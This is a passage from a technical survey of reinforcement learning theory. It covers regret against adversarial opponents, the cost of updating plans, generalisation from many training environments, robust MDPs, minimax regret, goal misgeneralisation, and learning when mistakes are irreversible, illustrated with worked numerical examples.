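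Regret can also be measured against policies that remember the whole episode so far. This makes no difference in a fixed MDP, where the best policy needs only the current state and step, but it does against an opponent. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) gives an example with one state and two actions, where the learner earns a reward only by matching the opponent's final move of the episode. The opponent plays a random sequence in each episode, so any learner succeeds half the time. A policy chosen in hindsight, however, could recognise each sequence from its earlier moves and predict the final one. Regret therefore grows linearly for about 2^H episodes, even if the opponent reveals its policy after each one.

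Sublinear regret is still possible in the long run. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for this stronger comparison and a matching lower bound. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour report the rate as √((SA)^H·K). For the ten-step river, (SA)^H is about 62 billion.

Learning is much easier if the opponent's power is limited. One way to limit it is to cap the total change in the transition probabilities. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (2023) proves a regret bound of order √K + C, where K is the number of episodes and C measures that change. But an opponent who controls even one state in every episode can make C grow in proportion to K.

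Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour instead assume that the opponent controls only certain steps of the episode, and can do anything there. If there are Λ such steps in a row and the learner knows which they are, its regret is of order

H·√(K·(SA)^(Λ+1)),

which is exponential in Λ but not in H. With one such step in the ten-step river, this is 120√K. A learner that doesn't know which steps the opponent controls can still achieve a regret of order K^(2/3).

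Tian and colleagues instead compare the learner's reward with a lower benchmark, the most it could guarantee against the worst possible opponent. Their algorithm achieves regret of order K^(2/3) over K episodes without seeing the opponent's actions.

### The cost of updating a plan

Even a learner that knows exactly what has changed may have to do a lot of computation. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, study a planner that knows the whole MDP and must keep an approximate value for the starting state. Each update changes one state-action pair at one step, and can be as small as moving probability from one next state to another. Over a long series of updates, they prove, the planner needs an average of about

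(SAH)^(1−o(1))

operations per update, where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as the problem grows. With a million states, ten actions and 100 steps, SAH is a billion. The bound holds even if the planner only has to tell whether the optimal value ever reaches H/4 or always stays below H/100.

The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that no algorithm can solve certain logic puzzles much faster than by trying every answer. Under this conjecture, it takes about n² operations to decide whether any set in one collection of n sets contains a set from a second collection of n sets, even if all other pairs barely overlap. Papadimitriou and Peng build the first collection into an MDP and use updates to present the second, one set at a time. The optimal value becomes high only when the planner's current MDP contains a match. Since this takes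 only about n updates, each must take about n operations on average.

The bound applies to the worst-case average over the series, so a single change may take little computation. Adding an action is also easier, and takes time polynomial in H and 1/ε for a value accurate to within ε. A new action can only raise the optimal values, whereas changing an existing one can raise or lower them. For other changes, Papadimitriou and Peng suggest that starting again, as restart methods already do, may be better than updating the old solution.

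## Does training on many environments give a guarantee for a new one?

Training on many environments can give a guarantee for a new one, but only on average, and only if the new one comes from the same distribution. For example, someone might draw n rivers at random from a large collection, train a policy on them, freeze it, and use it in another river drawn from the same collection.

In *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) distinguish two goals for this policy. The easier goal is to do as well, on average, as the best single policy for the whole collection. The harder is to do as well as the best policy for whichever environment comes up. A frozen policy generally can't achieve the second, even if it was chosen with perfect knowledge of the collection, because different environments may reward different actions, as in the earlier example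 with environments A and B.

### Choosing among N policies

The easier goal has a simple guarantee. Suppose we have N candidate policies and know the value of each one in n sampled environments. A policy's values in those environments are n independent numbers between 0 and H, so Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average is from the policy's average over the whole collection. Dividing δ among the N policies makes the limit hold for all of them at once, with probability at least 1−δ:

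|average over the sample − average over the collection| ≤ H√(ln(2N/δ) / (2n)).

Now we pick the policy with the best average over the sample. That policy may look too good by this margin, and the truly best policy may look too bad by the same margin. The chosen policy is therefore within

H√(2·ln(2N/δ) / n)

of the best candidate, averaged over the collection.

The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate policies. With H = 10 and δ = 0.05, choosing among 1,000 policies to within 1 takes about 2,100 environments, while choosing among all 2⁶⁰ deterministic policies for the ten-step river takes about 9,100.

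The guarantee assumes that we fix the candidates before seeing the sample, and that the training and deployment environments are independent draws from one distribution. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines the case where the two distributions differ. Even when the assumptions hold, a policy with a low average loss can still fail badly in some environments. For example, a policy that is optimal in 90% of environments and loses all 10 units of reward in the rest has an average loss of 1.

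### More environments or more episodes?

We usually have to estimate a policy's value from episodes. Suppose that a policy's value varies between environments with a standard deviation of 2, and that its total reward varies between episodes in the same environment with a standard deviation of 3. With m episodes in each of n environments, the typical error in its estimated average is

√(4/n + 9/(nm)).

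More episodes per environment shrink only the second term.

| Environments | Episodes in each | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 10 | unlimited | 0.63 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.11 |

Three of these rows each use 1,000 episodes in total, but the error is about six times smaller with 1,000 environments than with ten. Unlimited training in the same ten environments hardly reduces the error.

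Finding a good policy, rather than just evaluating one, requires enough environments and enough episodes in each. Ye and colleagues give an algorithm for finite MDPs that, in each round, computes optimistic values in every sampled environment, picks the policy with the highest average, and runs it for one episode in each environment. After enough rounds, it returns a randomly chosen policy from those it has played. If the total reward in an episode is scaled to at most 1, the algorithm gets within ε of the best single policy using about HSA/ε² environments and at most about H²S²A/ε² episodes in each, up to constants and logarithms. For the ten-step river and ε = 0.1, these expressions give 12,000 environments and 720,000 episodes in each.

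Learning from demonstrations has the same two requirements. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) bounds the loss of a policy that imitates an expert on m tasks, with n demonstrations of each. One term of the bound shrinks like 1/n and another like √(I/m), where I measures how much the expert's behaviour depends on information about the particular task. If m stays fixed, adding demonstrations cannot remove the second term.

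A learner with only a few training environments therefore needs other information to generalize to a new one. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) calls this impossible without enough structure or prior information, and suggests building the general form of the dynamics into the learner.

### Similar environments can hide a shared solution

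These bounds grow with the number of states, which is a problem when there are too many states to visit. A learner can often solve a single huge environment by exploring a small part of it. We might hope that it could generalise with as little exploration, at least if the environments are very similar and share an optimal policy.

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, prove that learning from many environments can be intractable even when the environments are similar. Under their similarity condition, Weak Proximity, all environments share the same states and actions, their rewards and transition probabilities differ only slightly, and one policy is near-optimal from the starting state in every environment. They also give the learner a simulator and count only its queries, not the environments it samples. Even so, for some collections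 of environments, the number of queries needed to find a good policy grows exponentially with the horizon H.

The difficult collection uses a binary tree with H levels, in which each action leads to one of two branches. Halfway down, the tree has split into 2^(H/2−1) subtrees. In every environment, each subtree contains one path whose many small rewards add up to 1.

- In all but one of the subtrees, the rewarding path is in the same position. That position changes from one environment to the next.
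- In the remaining subtree, the path never changes. It leads to a secret leaf and gives the full reward in every environment.

A learner can easily solve one environment. It picks any subtree, searches a level near the subtree's top for the first reward, and follows the rewards down. With H = 100, this can take about two million queries. But the path it finds almost certainly works only in that environment, and such a path earns at most 2/H, or 0.02, on average over the collection. To find the shared path, the learner has to locate the one unusual subtree among about 560 trillion, and searching the others gives it no information about where that subtree is.

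The environments in this example have identical transitions, and their rewards at any step differ by at most about 0.034. When the total reward is at most 1, the simulation lemma implies that differences much smaller than 1/H barely change a policy's value, so a learner could solve one environment and use the same policy in all of them. Generalising can become exponentially hard once the differences are of order 1/H. Malik, Li and Ravikumar prove the same result for environments that differ only in their transitions. They also show that even a learner that can adapt at deployment may need exponentially many training queries to solve a new environment substantially faster than from scratch.

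Their stronger condition, Strong Proximity, requires the shared policy to be near-optimal from every state, not just the starting state. The tree violates it because the best path from most states depends on the environment. If the environments also share deterministic transitions, this algorithm finds a good policy efficiently:

1. Start with an empty sequence of actions.
2. Sample a set of environments. In each, play the sequence so far and then try every possible next action.
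3. For each action, add its immediate reward to an estimate of the most the learner could earn afterwards in that environment. Average the totals over the environments.
4. Append the action with the highest average, and repeat until the episode is full.

In the upper half of the tree, this algorithm would be unable to tell which action is better. Every action there leads to a state from which some path still earns 1, so all the averages tie, even though each environment needs a different path. Under Strong Proximity, one policy can come close to the best value in every environment, so an action with a high average works across environments.

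With H = 10, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, step 2 needs about 67,000 environments each time. The assumption of shared deterministic transitions is very restrictive, and Malik and colleagues describe the result as preliminary. They suggest that the necessary and sufficient condition is somewhere between the two.

### When the learner can keep learning

A learner that is allowed to update its policy during deployment can aim for the best policy for the specific environment it faces. Ye and colleagues measure this learner's regret over K deployment episodes, averaged over the collection of environments, and ask how much training on other environments can reduce that regret.

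Training can greatly reduce regret over a limited deployment. Their algorithm prepares a short list of policies, each with a predicted value, so that almost every environment in the collection has a near-optimal policy on the list. At deployment, it plays the policy with the highest predicted value. If the rewards differ too much from the prediction, it crosses that policy off and tries the next. This again uses optimism. As long as the right policy is still on the list, the policy being played either earns at least the right policy's predicted value, up to a small error, or is soon crossed off.

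The regret over K episodes is about √(CK), where C is the number of environments needed to cover all but a fraction 1/√K of the probability. The rate for learning from scratch is √(SAHK) when the total reward per episode is at most 1. With 1,000 states (S), ten actions (A), 20 steps (H) and 10,000 episodes (K), √(SAHK) is about 45,000, which is more than the maximum possible regret of 10,000. If the collection contains only 20 environments, √(CK) is about 450, but training requires on the order of CK = 200,000 sampled environments, ignoring constants and logarithms.

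No amount of training can improve on √(CK) in the worst case. If every environment in a very large collection is equally likely, C is large and the list helps little. If the probabilities fall exponentially from the most common environment to the rarest, C grows only like the logarithm of K.

The benefit of training can almost disappear over a very long deployment. Ye and colleagues construct a family of one-step tasks in which a learner that knows the exact distribution still has at least one sixteenth of the regret of a learner that knows nothing about it, once K is large enough. Training supplies a fixed amount of information, but a longer deployment requires the learner to distinguish between actions that are closer in value. If training provides as much evidence as 100 tries of an action, it makes up half of the total after 100 tries in deployment, but only 0.01% after a million.

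When the learner cannot adapt and large losses are unacceptable, Ye and colleagues recommend training in an environment close to the intended one rather than training on a diverse set and hoping that the policy generalises. This advice assumes that the user knows roughly where the policy will be used.

### Why a new environment is partly hidden

A frozen policy with memory can still react to what happens within an episode. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows why this matters even when the agent can see the full state.

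They describe a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or follow a map at the entrance. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so standard training teaches it to always use the map. In a new zoo, it might read the map correctly only 80% of the time. Looking through the windows would then work better, although it was the worse choice in every training zoo.

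The training data leave several environments possible. At deployment, the agent is in one of them and can't observe which. Its task is therefore a partially observed MDP (POMDP), where the hidden part of the state is the identity of the environment. Ghosh and colleagues call this an "epistemic POMDP" because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge. If the agent's prior beliefs are correct, a policy's value in this task equals its expected reward in the new environment. The best policy generally needs memory, since earlier events in the episode help to identify the environment. The best policy without memory may need to randomize its actions.

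In a version of their second example, an agent guesses the label of an image until it is right or has made 20 guesses. Each wrong guess gives a reward of −1. Suppose the agent considers three labels possible for a new image, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess the likeliest label | 8.0 |
| Guess at random, in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities | 1.7 |
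| Try the labels in order of probability | 0.5 |

The first strategy gets all 20 guesses wrong in 40% of cases. The second is the best strategy without memory, and the third is the best overall. All three do equally well on the training images because the agent has already learned the right labels, so training reward doesn't favor the third. When Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN on a similar task with images of clothing, it learned the first strategy.

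The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is about the environment, so adding an arbitrary amount is not a reliable solution. Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, trains four policies on different resamplings of the training levels and penalises disagreement between them. The combined policy can choose any action that at least one of the four favours. With 200 training levels, LEEP did better than PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth.

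In two of the same games, Zisselman and colleagues showed human demonstrators only their immediate surroundings, so they had to search the maze instead of heading for the goal. The learner still saw the whole screen. It generalised better from these demonstrations than from those of players who saw the whole screen, as the smaller I in the bound would suggest.

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains language models to gather information in a similar way. The model plays several episodes of games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, and its choices can depend on the whole history. The tests use different games, such as Mastermind, which the model must learn to play from experience without any change to its weights.

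### How many environments do learners need in practice?

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen to measure how well agents generalize to new levels. Each of its 16 games can generate an almost unlimited number of levels. They trained PPO on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested it on new ones. Every run lasted 200 million steps, so an agent had about two million steps per level when training on 100 levels and about 2,000 when training on 100,000.

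Agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, a larger training set eventually improved performance on the training levels too. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to easier levels helping the agent learn harder ones.

In another test, they trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, starting each episode from the first. The agents became competent at the early levels, but randomizing the order showed that they had learned almost nothing general. More training can even make performance on new levels worse. When Ghosh and colleagues trained PPO on only 50 maze levels, its performance on new levels fell during training until it was below that of the untrained, random policy.

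The simple bound explains why more levels help but greatly overestimates how many are needed. A network with a million 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2^32,000,000 policies, so the bound becomes informative only after about 44 million levels.

Recent experiments with language models vary the number of kinds of task instead of the number of levels. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments, each generating endless problems of one kind, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of these environments and tested them on 50 others. All four models did better when trained on more environments. Since a single environment supplies unlimited problems, the improvement came from variety, not the amount of data. The training and test environments were random selections from the same 400, so this experiment is close to the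 setting of the simple bound.

The benefit also extended to tasks outside the collection. Training one model on all 400 environments raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, while continuing its original training raised it by 0.49 points with more than three times the computing power. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. A model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments did better on mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming problems. That comparison is less clear because the two training sets differ in more than variety.

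Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, trained a model on finite MDPs with randomly generated transitions and rewards. The model learns a new task from its record of past actions and rewards, without changing its weights. When trained on too few tasks, it only learned to recognise which of them it had been given. It needed at least 10,000 different training tasks before it could learn unfamiliar ones. The models that generalised more widely also took longer to adapt to each new task. Similarly, Ye and colleagues' regret bound grows with the number of environments the learner has to tell apart.

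## Does preparing for the worst environment restore the guarantee?

Preparing for the worst environment restores part of the guarantee. Training on a collection of environments limits only a frozen policy's average loss. A designer can instead specify the environments that might occur in deployment and choose the policy with the highest minimum reward across them. This guarantees at least that reward in every environment in the set, but the policy may still earn much less than the best policy for the environment it ends up in.

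### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP has a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single table. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, build this set around a nominal model, which is normally the training environment. A policy's robust value is its value in the worst member of the set:

V_rob^π(s) = the smallest V^π(s) over all transition probabilities P in the set.

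The aim is to find the policy with the highest robust value. To keep this solvable, theorists usually assume that the set is **rectangular**, meaning that the row of probabilities for each state-action pair can vary independently of all the other rows. We can then find the worst row for each pair separately, and the Bellman equation needs only one change:

Qₕ(s,a) = r(s,a) + the smallest Σ P(s′|s,a) · Vₕ₊₁(s′) over the allowed rows for (s,a),

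where Vₕ(s) is again the largest Qₕ(s,a) over actions. As before, we solve it backwards from the last step. If the rows were linked, the worst row for one pair might rule out the worst row for another, and we could no longer treat the pairs one at a time.

Many papers allow every row within total variation distance σ of the nominal one. We can then easily compute the smallest average by moving a total probability of σ from the next states with the highest values to the state with the lowest. This reverses UCRL2's optimistic calculation, which moves probability to the state with the highest value.

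The six-state river shows how robust and ordinary choices can differ. Suppose that after deployment, right strokes in the first five states may be up to 0.15 less likely to succeed than in training, and that the swimmer stays put more often instead. The swimmer starts in the first state with six steps to go. In the training river, starting with a right stroke is worth 0.0080 and starting with a left stroke is worth 0.0030, so the ordinary choice is right. In the hardest river in the set, a right stroke from a middle state succeeds with probability 0.20 instead of 0.35. Starting right is worth 0.0026 there and starting left is still worth 0.0030, so the robust choice is left.

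The ordinary plan therefore starts by swimming right, and the robust plan starts by swimming left. The robust plan gains 0.0004 in the hardest river but loses 0.0050 if the river has not changed. The two plans differ only when the set allows the chance of success in the middle states to fall below about 0.23.

Rectangular sets can also make a policy more cautious than the designer intended. If only one stretch of the river can slow down, but nobody knows which, a rectangular set has to let every stretch vary. It then includes a river in which all of them slow down at once.

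### How much data does a robust policy need?

With a simulator of the nominal model, the learner samples every state-action pair equally often and estimates each pair's next-state distribution. It then puts a set of the chosen size around each estimate and solves the robust Bellman equation. Ordinary learning in a discounted task takes about SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) samples. Robust learning can take more or fewer, depending on how the designer measures distance between distributions.

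For sets based on total variation, Shi and colleagues prove that the number of samples is of order

SA / (ε²(1−γ)² · max{1−γ, σ}),

up to logarithms, with a matching lower bound for almost the whole range of σ. With γ = 0.95 and σ = 0.5, this is a tenth of the ordinary number. The saving comes from the values themselves. In the worst case, the agent falls to the worst state with probability σ at every step, so the advantage of being in a good state lasts only about 1/σ steps. Robust values therefore differ by about 2 between states instead of by up to 20, and smaller differences take fewer samples to estimate.

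The chi-squared divergence gives the opposite result. It is

Σ (P(s′) − P₀(s′))² / P₀(s′), summed over next states,

where P₀ is the nominal row, so a change to a rare transition counts for more than the same change to a common one. For a radius σ of 1 or more, Chen and colleagues give matching upper and lower bounds of order

SA·σ / (ε²(1−γ)⁴).

With γ = 0.95 and σ = 1, that is about 20 times the ordinary number. In the 2023 analysis, the two bounds matched only for σ near 1. The newer lower bound also shows that learning with a chi-squared set never takes fewer samples than the ordinary problem.

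The difference arises because a chi-squared set magnifies estimation errors. Suppose an action leads to a worthless state with probability 0.01. A total variation radius of 0.1 allows this probability to rise to 0.11, and a chi-squared radius of 1 allows almost the same. If the learner estimates the probability as 0.02 instead of 0.01, the worst case under total variation becomes 0.12, so the error is still 0.01. Under chi-squared, the worst case becomes 0.16, so the error grows to about 0.05.

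Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(s′)·ln(P(s′)/P₀(s′)). Early bounds for KL sets contained a factor of e^(1/(1−γ)), which is about 485 million at γ = 0.95. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds. The number of samples needed depends on the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model, which is 0.05 in the river. With that value, γ = 0.95 and a radius of 0.5, the paper's bounds imply that robust learning needs between 16 and 29 times as many samples as ordinary learning, ignoring constants and logarithms. For very small sets, it needs about the same number as ordinary learning.

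*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) establishes the optimal number of simulator samples for total variation sets in tasks that never restart. It leaves open how a learner should explore such a task without a simulator.

### States that training never reaches

Without a simulator, a learner may never see some states that matter in deployment. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) call this the "curse of support shift" and prove that it can make robust learning impossible.

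Their example has a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad state that gives none. Each episode lasts three steps and starts in the good state. In training the learner never leaves the good state, so it cannot find out which of two actions in the bad state is more likely to lead back.

Suppose the better action succeeds with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, and total variation may reach 0.1. In the worst case, the learner enters the bad state after the first step with probability 0.1, and choosing the wrong action there lowers the expected reward by 0.8. The wrong choice therefore lowers the policy's robust value by 0.08. Either action could be the better one, and as with environments A and B, a policy's losses in the two cases always add up to the same amount, here 0.08. One of them is therefore at least 0.04 per episode, or 400 over 10,000 episodes. With longer episodes,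 Lu and colleagues get a lower bound of order ρHK on regret, meaning the shortfall in robust value added up over training episodes, where ρ is the radius of the set.

Reaching the bad state occasionally in training doesn't help much if it happens with a probability of only 2^−H, because the learner then needs exponentially many episodes to learn about it.

Learning becomes possible again if the MDP has a state from which even the best policy earns nothing in the worst case. A robot that has fallen over and can't get up is in such a state. The worst member of a total variation set then moves probability to that state, where no decision makes any difference. Transitions to the other states become no more likely than they were in training, so states that were rare in training stay rare. Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues' algorithm OPROVI-TV finds a near-optimal robust policy within about

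min{H, 1/ρ} · SAH²/ε²

episodes. At ρ = 0 this is the ordinary rate, SAH³/ε². As with a simulator, a larger set reduces the amount of data needed. Lu and colleagues apply the result to a warehouse that learns how much stock to order from simulated demand, when real demand may differ.

Chi-squared and KL sets exclude transitions that are impossible in training, but they can still make a rare state common. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the difficulty of a task by its **supremal visitation ratio**, C. This is the largest ratio, across all policies, states and steps, between the probability of being in a state in the worst case and the probability in training. If a policy is in some state at a given step in 1 of 10,000 training episodes but 1 of 10 worst-case episodes,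 C is at least 1,000.

For all three kinds of set, He and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret that grows like √(CK), and a lower bound with the same dependence on C and K. The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to C. They also construct tasks in which C is 2^(2A), which is exponential in the number of actions, A. *ORVIT* (2025) studies the same problem for a general class of distance measures, also without assuming that the learner starts with a policy that explores well.

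In a small simulated task, He and colleagues compared their robust learner with an ordinary one. The ordinary policy's reward fell sharply as the deployment environment became less like the training environment, and every robust policy did better than it once the perturbation exceeded 0.6. In Frozen Lake, a standard test in which an agent must cross ice without falling into holes, the robust learner did better in most but not all of the altered environments.

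### Choosing the set

A robust guarantee applies only to the environments in the set. The river set above includes weaker right strokes but not left strokes that fail, so the robust value of 0.0030 is no longer guaranteed if left strokes stop working. The designer can't determine how large the set should be from the data alone, because they come from the training environment, and has to judge how far deployment might differ.

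A set large enough to include every plausible change can produce a very cautious policy. Wang and colleagues show that once the radius of a KL set reaches ln(1/p), where p is the smallest positive transition probability, the set allows any outcome that was possible in training to become certain. For the river, this happens at a radius of about 3. In the worst case, swimming right then never gets the swimmer to the last state, so the robust policy is to stay at the left end and collect the small reward. With γ = 0.95, that is worth 0.01 from the first state, compared with at least 0.47 for always swimming right in an unchanged river.

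To learn this policy, the learner only has to find out which transitions are possible. This takes about SA/p samples, or 240 for the river, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number doesn't depend on ε.

Nor does robustness help with environments A and B, where no policy can guarantee more than the coin-tosser's H/2.

### Minimax regret

The robust swimmer gave up 0.0050 in the unchanged river to gain 0.0004 in the hardest one, because worst-case value doesn't measure what a policy could have earned in easier environments. With **minimax regret**, we account for this by subtracting each policy's value from the best value possible in each environment in the set, then choosing the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

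| First stroke | Value, unchanged river | Value, hardest river | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.0080 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 0.0004 |
| Left | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0050 |

Judged by its lowest value, the left stroke is better. Judged by its largest regret, the right stroke is much better.

The two criteria also differ when the reward in one environment is unreachable. Suppose a set of mazes includes one in which walls completely surround the reward. Every policy earns nothing there, so all policies have the same worst-case value, and maximizing that value gives no reason to prefer a good policy to a useless one. Every policy also has zero regret in that maze, so the maze doesn't affect a choice based on minimax regret.

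### When a policy learns the wrong goal

A policy can remain skilful in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal, which is called **goal misgeneralisation**. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Going to the corner then earns almost as much in training as going to the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else in deployment, the mouse may still navigate efficiently to the corner and miss the cheese.

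*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this problem. It calls each version of the environment a level, and compares a true goal (the cheese) with a proxy goal (the corner).

- In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- In a C-distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal.

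In a **proxy-distinguishing shift**, a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The shift is dangerous when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average return over training levels, with returns between 0 and 1. If α is at most ε, some policy is within ε of optimal in training but, in deployment, is optimal for the proxy goal and loses more than βC on the true goal. A policy that follows the proxy goal in every level loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, which make up only a share α of training. With α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, a policy within 0.01 of optimal in training can lose more than 0.5 in deployment. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy.

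This can't happen under minimax regret. Any policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the smallest possible is also within ε of optimal on the true goal, for every deployment distribution over the same levels. The proof assumes that the policy can see which level it is in. A single policy can then be optimal in every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero, and a policy within ε of that minimum loses at most ε in any level. The agent facing environments A and B could not avoid a large loss because it could not tell which one it was in. For levels that the policy can see only in part, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker bound that adds the regret no policy can avoid.

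The theorem also assumes that the designer can train the policy on distinguishing levels and reward it correctly there. A reward function that is wrong in unusual levels would reinforce the wrong behaviour.

### Mazes, keys and chests

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three grid worlds and measured success on the distinguishing levels. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels have three keys and ten chests, so every key is useful. The test levels have ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more than it needs.

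The ordinary method, domain randomisation, draws training levels from a fixed distribution. The alternatives approximate minimax regret by training the agent more on levels where its estimated regret is high. PLR⊥ stores and replays these levels, and ACCEL also makes small random changes to them.

With domain randomisation, the mouse pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% or more of training. In the dish task, 1% was enough. In the corner task, every regret-based method learned the right goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with an exact calculation of the highest possible return in each level did best, learning the right goal in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

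That calculation used a graph algorithm written for each task, which a designer would not normally have. The practical alternative estimates regret as the highest return the agent has achieved in a level minus its current average. In the key task, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation. The agent rarely achieved a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate of what was possible there was too low, and the levels that most needed practice appeared to have little regret.

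The other regret-based combinations also failed when distinguishing levels were rare enough. PLR⊥ can replay only levels it has already drawn, so it can't help if the training distribution contains no distinguishing levels. In a separate experiment without such levels in the training distribution, ACCEL could still prevent goal misgeneralisation, but only when its random changes could create them.

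## What if a mistake cannot be undone?

If one action can cause permanent damage, no learner can guarantee low regret by trial and error alone. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls a state a trap if entering it makes regret grow at least in proportion to the length of the run. The theorems for UCBVI, UCRL2 and R-MAX either assume that mistakes are reversible or exclude the loss after the learner enters a trap.

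### Four ways to count one fatal mistake

Take an environment with two states. In the starting state, action a gives a reward of 1 and leaves the learner where it is. Action b gives no reward and moves the learner to a trap, where no action ever gives a reward. Suppose a learner tries b first, and after that chooses a whenever it is in the starting state.

| How we count the loss | Result |
|---|---|
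| Episodic regret, with a restart every 10 steps | 10 |
| PAC-MDP mistakes, γ = 0.95 | 1 |
| Discounted regret from the current state, γ = 0.95 | 20 |
| Average-reward regret over a million steps | 1,000,000 |

In the episodic task, the restart takes the learner out of the trap, so it loses one episode's reward. The PAC-MDP count that Strehl and colleagues use and the discounted regret both compare the learner with the best policy from its current state. No policy earns any reward in the trap, so neither measure adds loss after the first step.

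Jaksch and colleagues pointed out this difference when they introduced UCRL2. They wrote that Strehl and Littman measure regret "along the trajectory taken by the learning algorithm", whereas they themselves use the optimal policy's rewards "along the trajectory of the optimal policy". Their example sets γ to 0, so that only the immediate reward matters. With that setting, a swimmer who stays at the left end of the river and collects 0.0005 per step has no regret by Strehl and Littman's measure, but loses about 0.86 per step by that of Jaksch and colleagues.

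Average-reward regret counts the whole loss, but the trap makes the diameter infinite, so UCRL2's guarantee does not cover the example. Jaksch and colleagues wrote that a finite diameter "seems necessary for interesting bounds on the regret". TUCRL can learn when the diameter is infinite, but Fruit and colleagues assume the learner starts in a group of states that can all reach each other. They compare the learner with the best policy for that group.

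### Why no learner can avoid every trap

Kosoy's proof adds a second environment, identical except that a and b have swapped effects. Let q be the probability that the learner's first action is a. This probability is the same in both environments, because the learner has not seen anything yet. In the original environment, the learner enters the trap at once with probability 1−q and then loses 1 on each of the T steps. In the swapped environment, it does so with probability q. Therefore

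regret in the original + regret in the swapped environment ≥ (1−q)T + qT = T,

and at least one of the two is T/2 or more. Over a million steps, that is a loss of at least 500,000.

This result is stronger than the one for environments A and B, where a learner that remembered its first reward could switch actions after one step. Here the first reward also reveals which action was right, but by then the learner may be unable to use the information. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

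Optimism is dangerous when mistakes cannot be undone, because it favours untried actions. According to Kosoy, algorithms with sublinear regret on sufficiently general classes of restarting tasks eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### From a simulator that restarts to a world that does not

In a simulator, a learner can enter a trap thousands of times without real harm. If the simulator is accurate, the learner finds out which actions lead to traps before deployment. But a policy that is nearly optimal when episodes restart can still do very badly without restarts.

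Suppose the trained policy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of entering a trap in each episode and is otherwise optimal. With restarts, it loses at most 0.1% of the available reward. If it then runs without restarts for the length of 10,000 episodes, it avoids the trap for about 1,000 episodes on average, so it loses about 90% of the reward. To keep the loss to 1%, the chance of entering the trap would have to be about 2 in a million per episode. That is 500 times smaller, and since the amount of training grows like 1/ε², guaranteeing this takes about 250,000 times as many training episodes.

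This calculation assumes that the simulator contains the trap. If it does not, the training data may be the same whichever action is fatal in deployment, and the two-environment proof applies again. Kosoy is concerned with tasks like surgery or controlling a spacecraft when no simulation reflects every relevant detail.

### Starting from actions known to be safe

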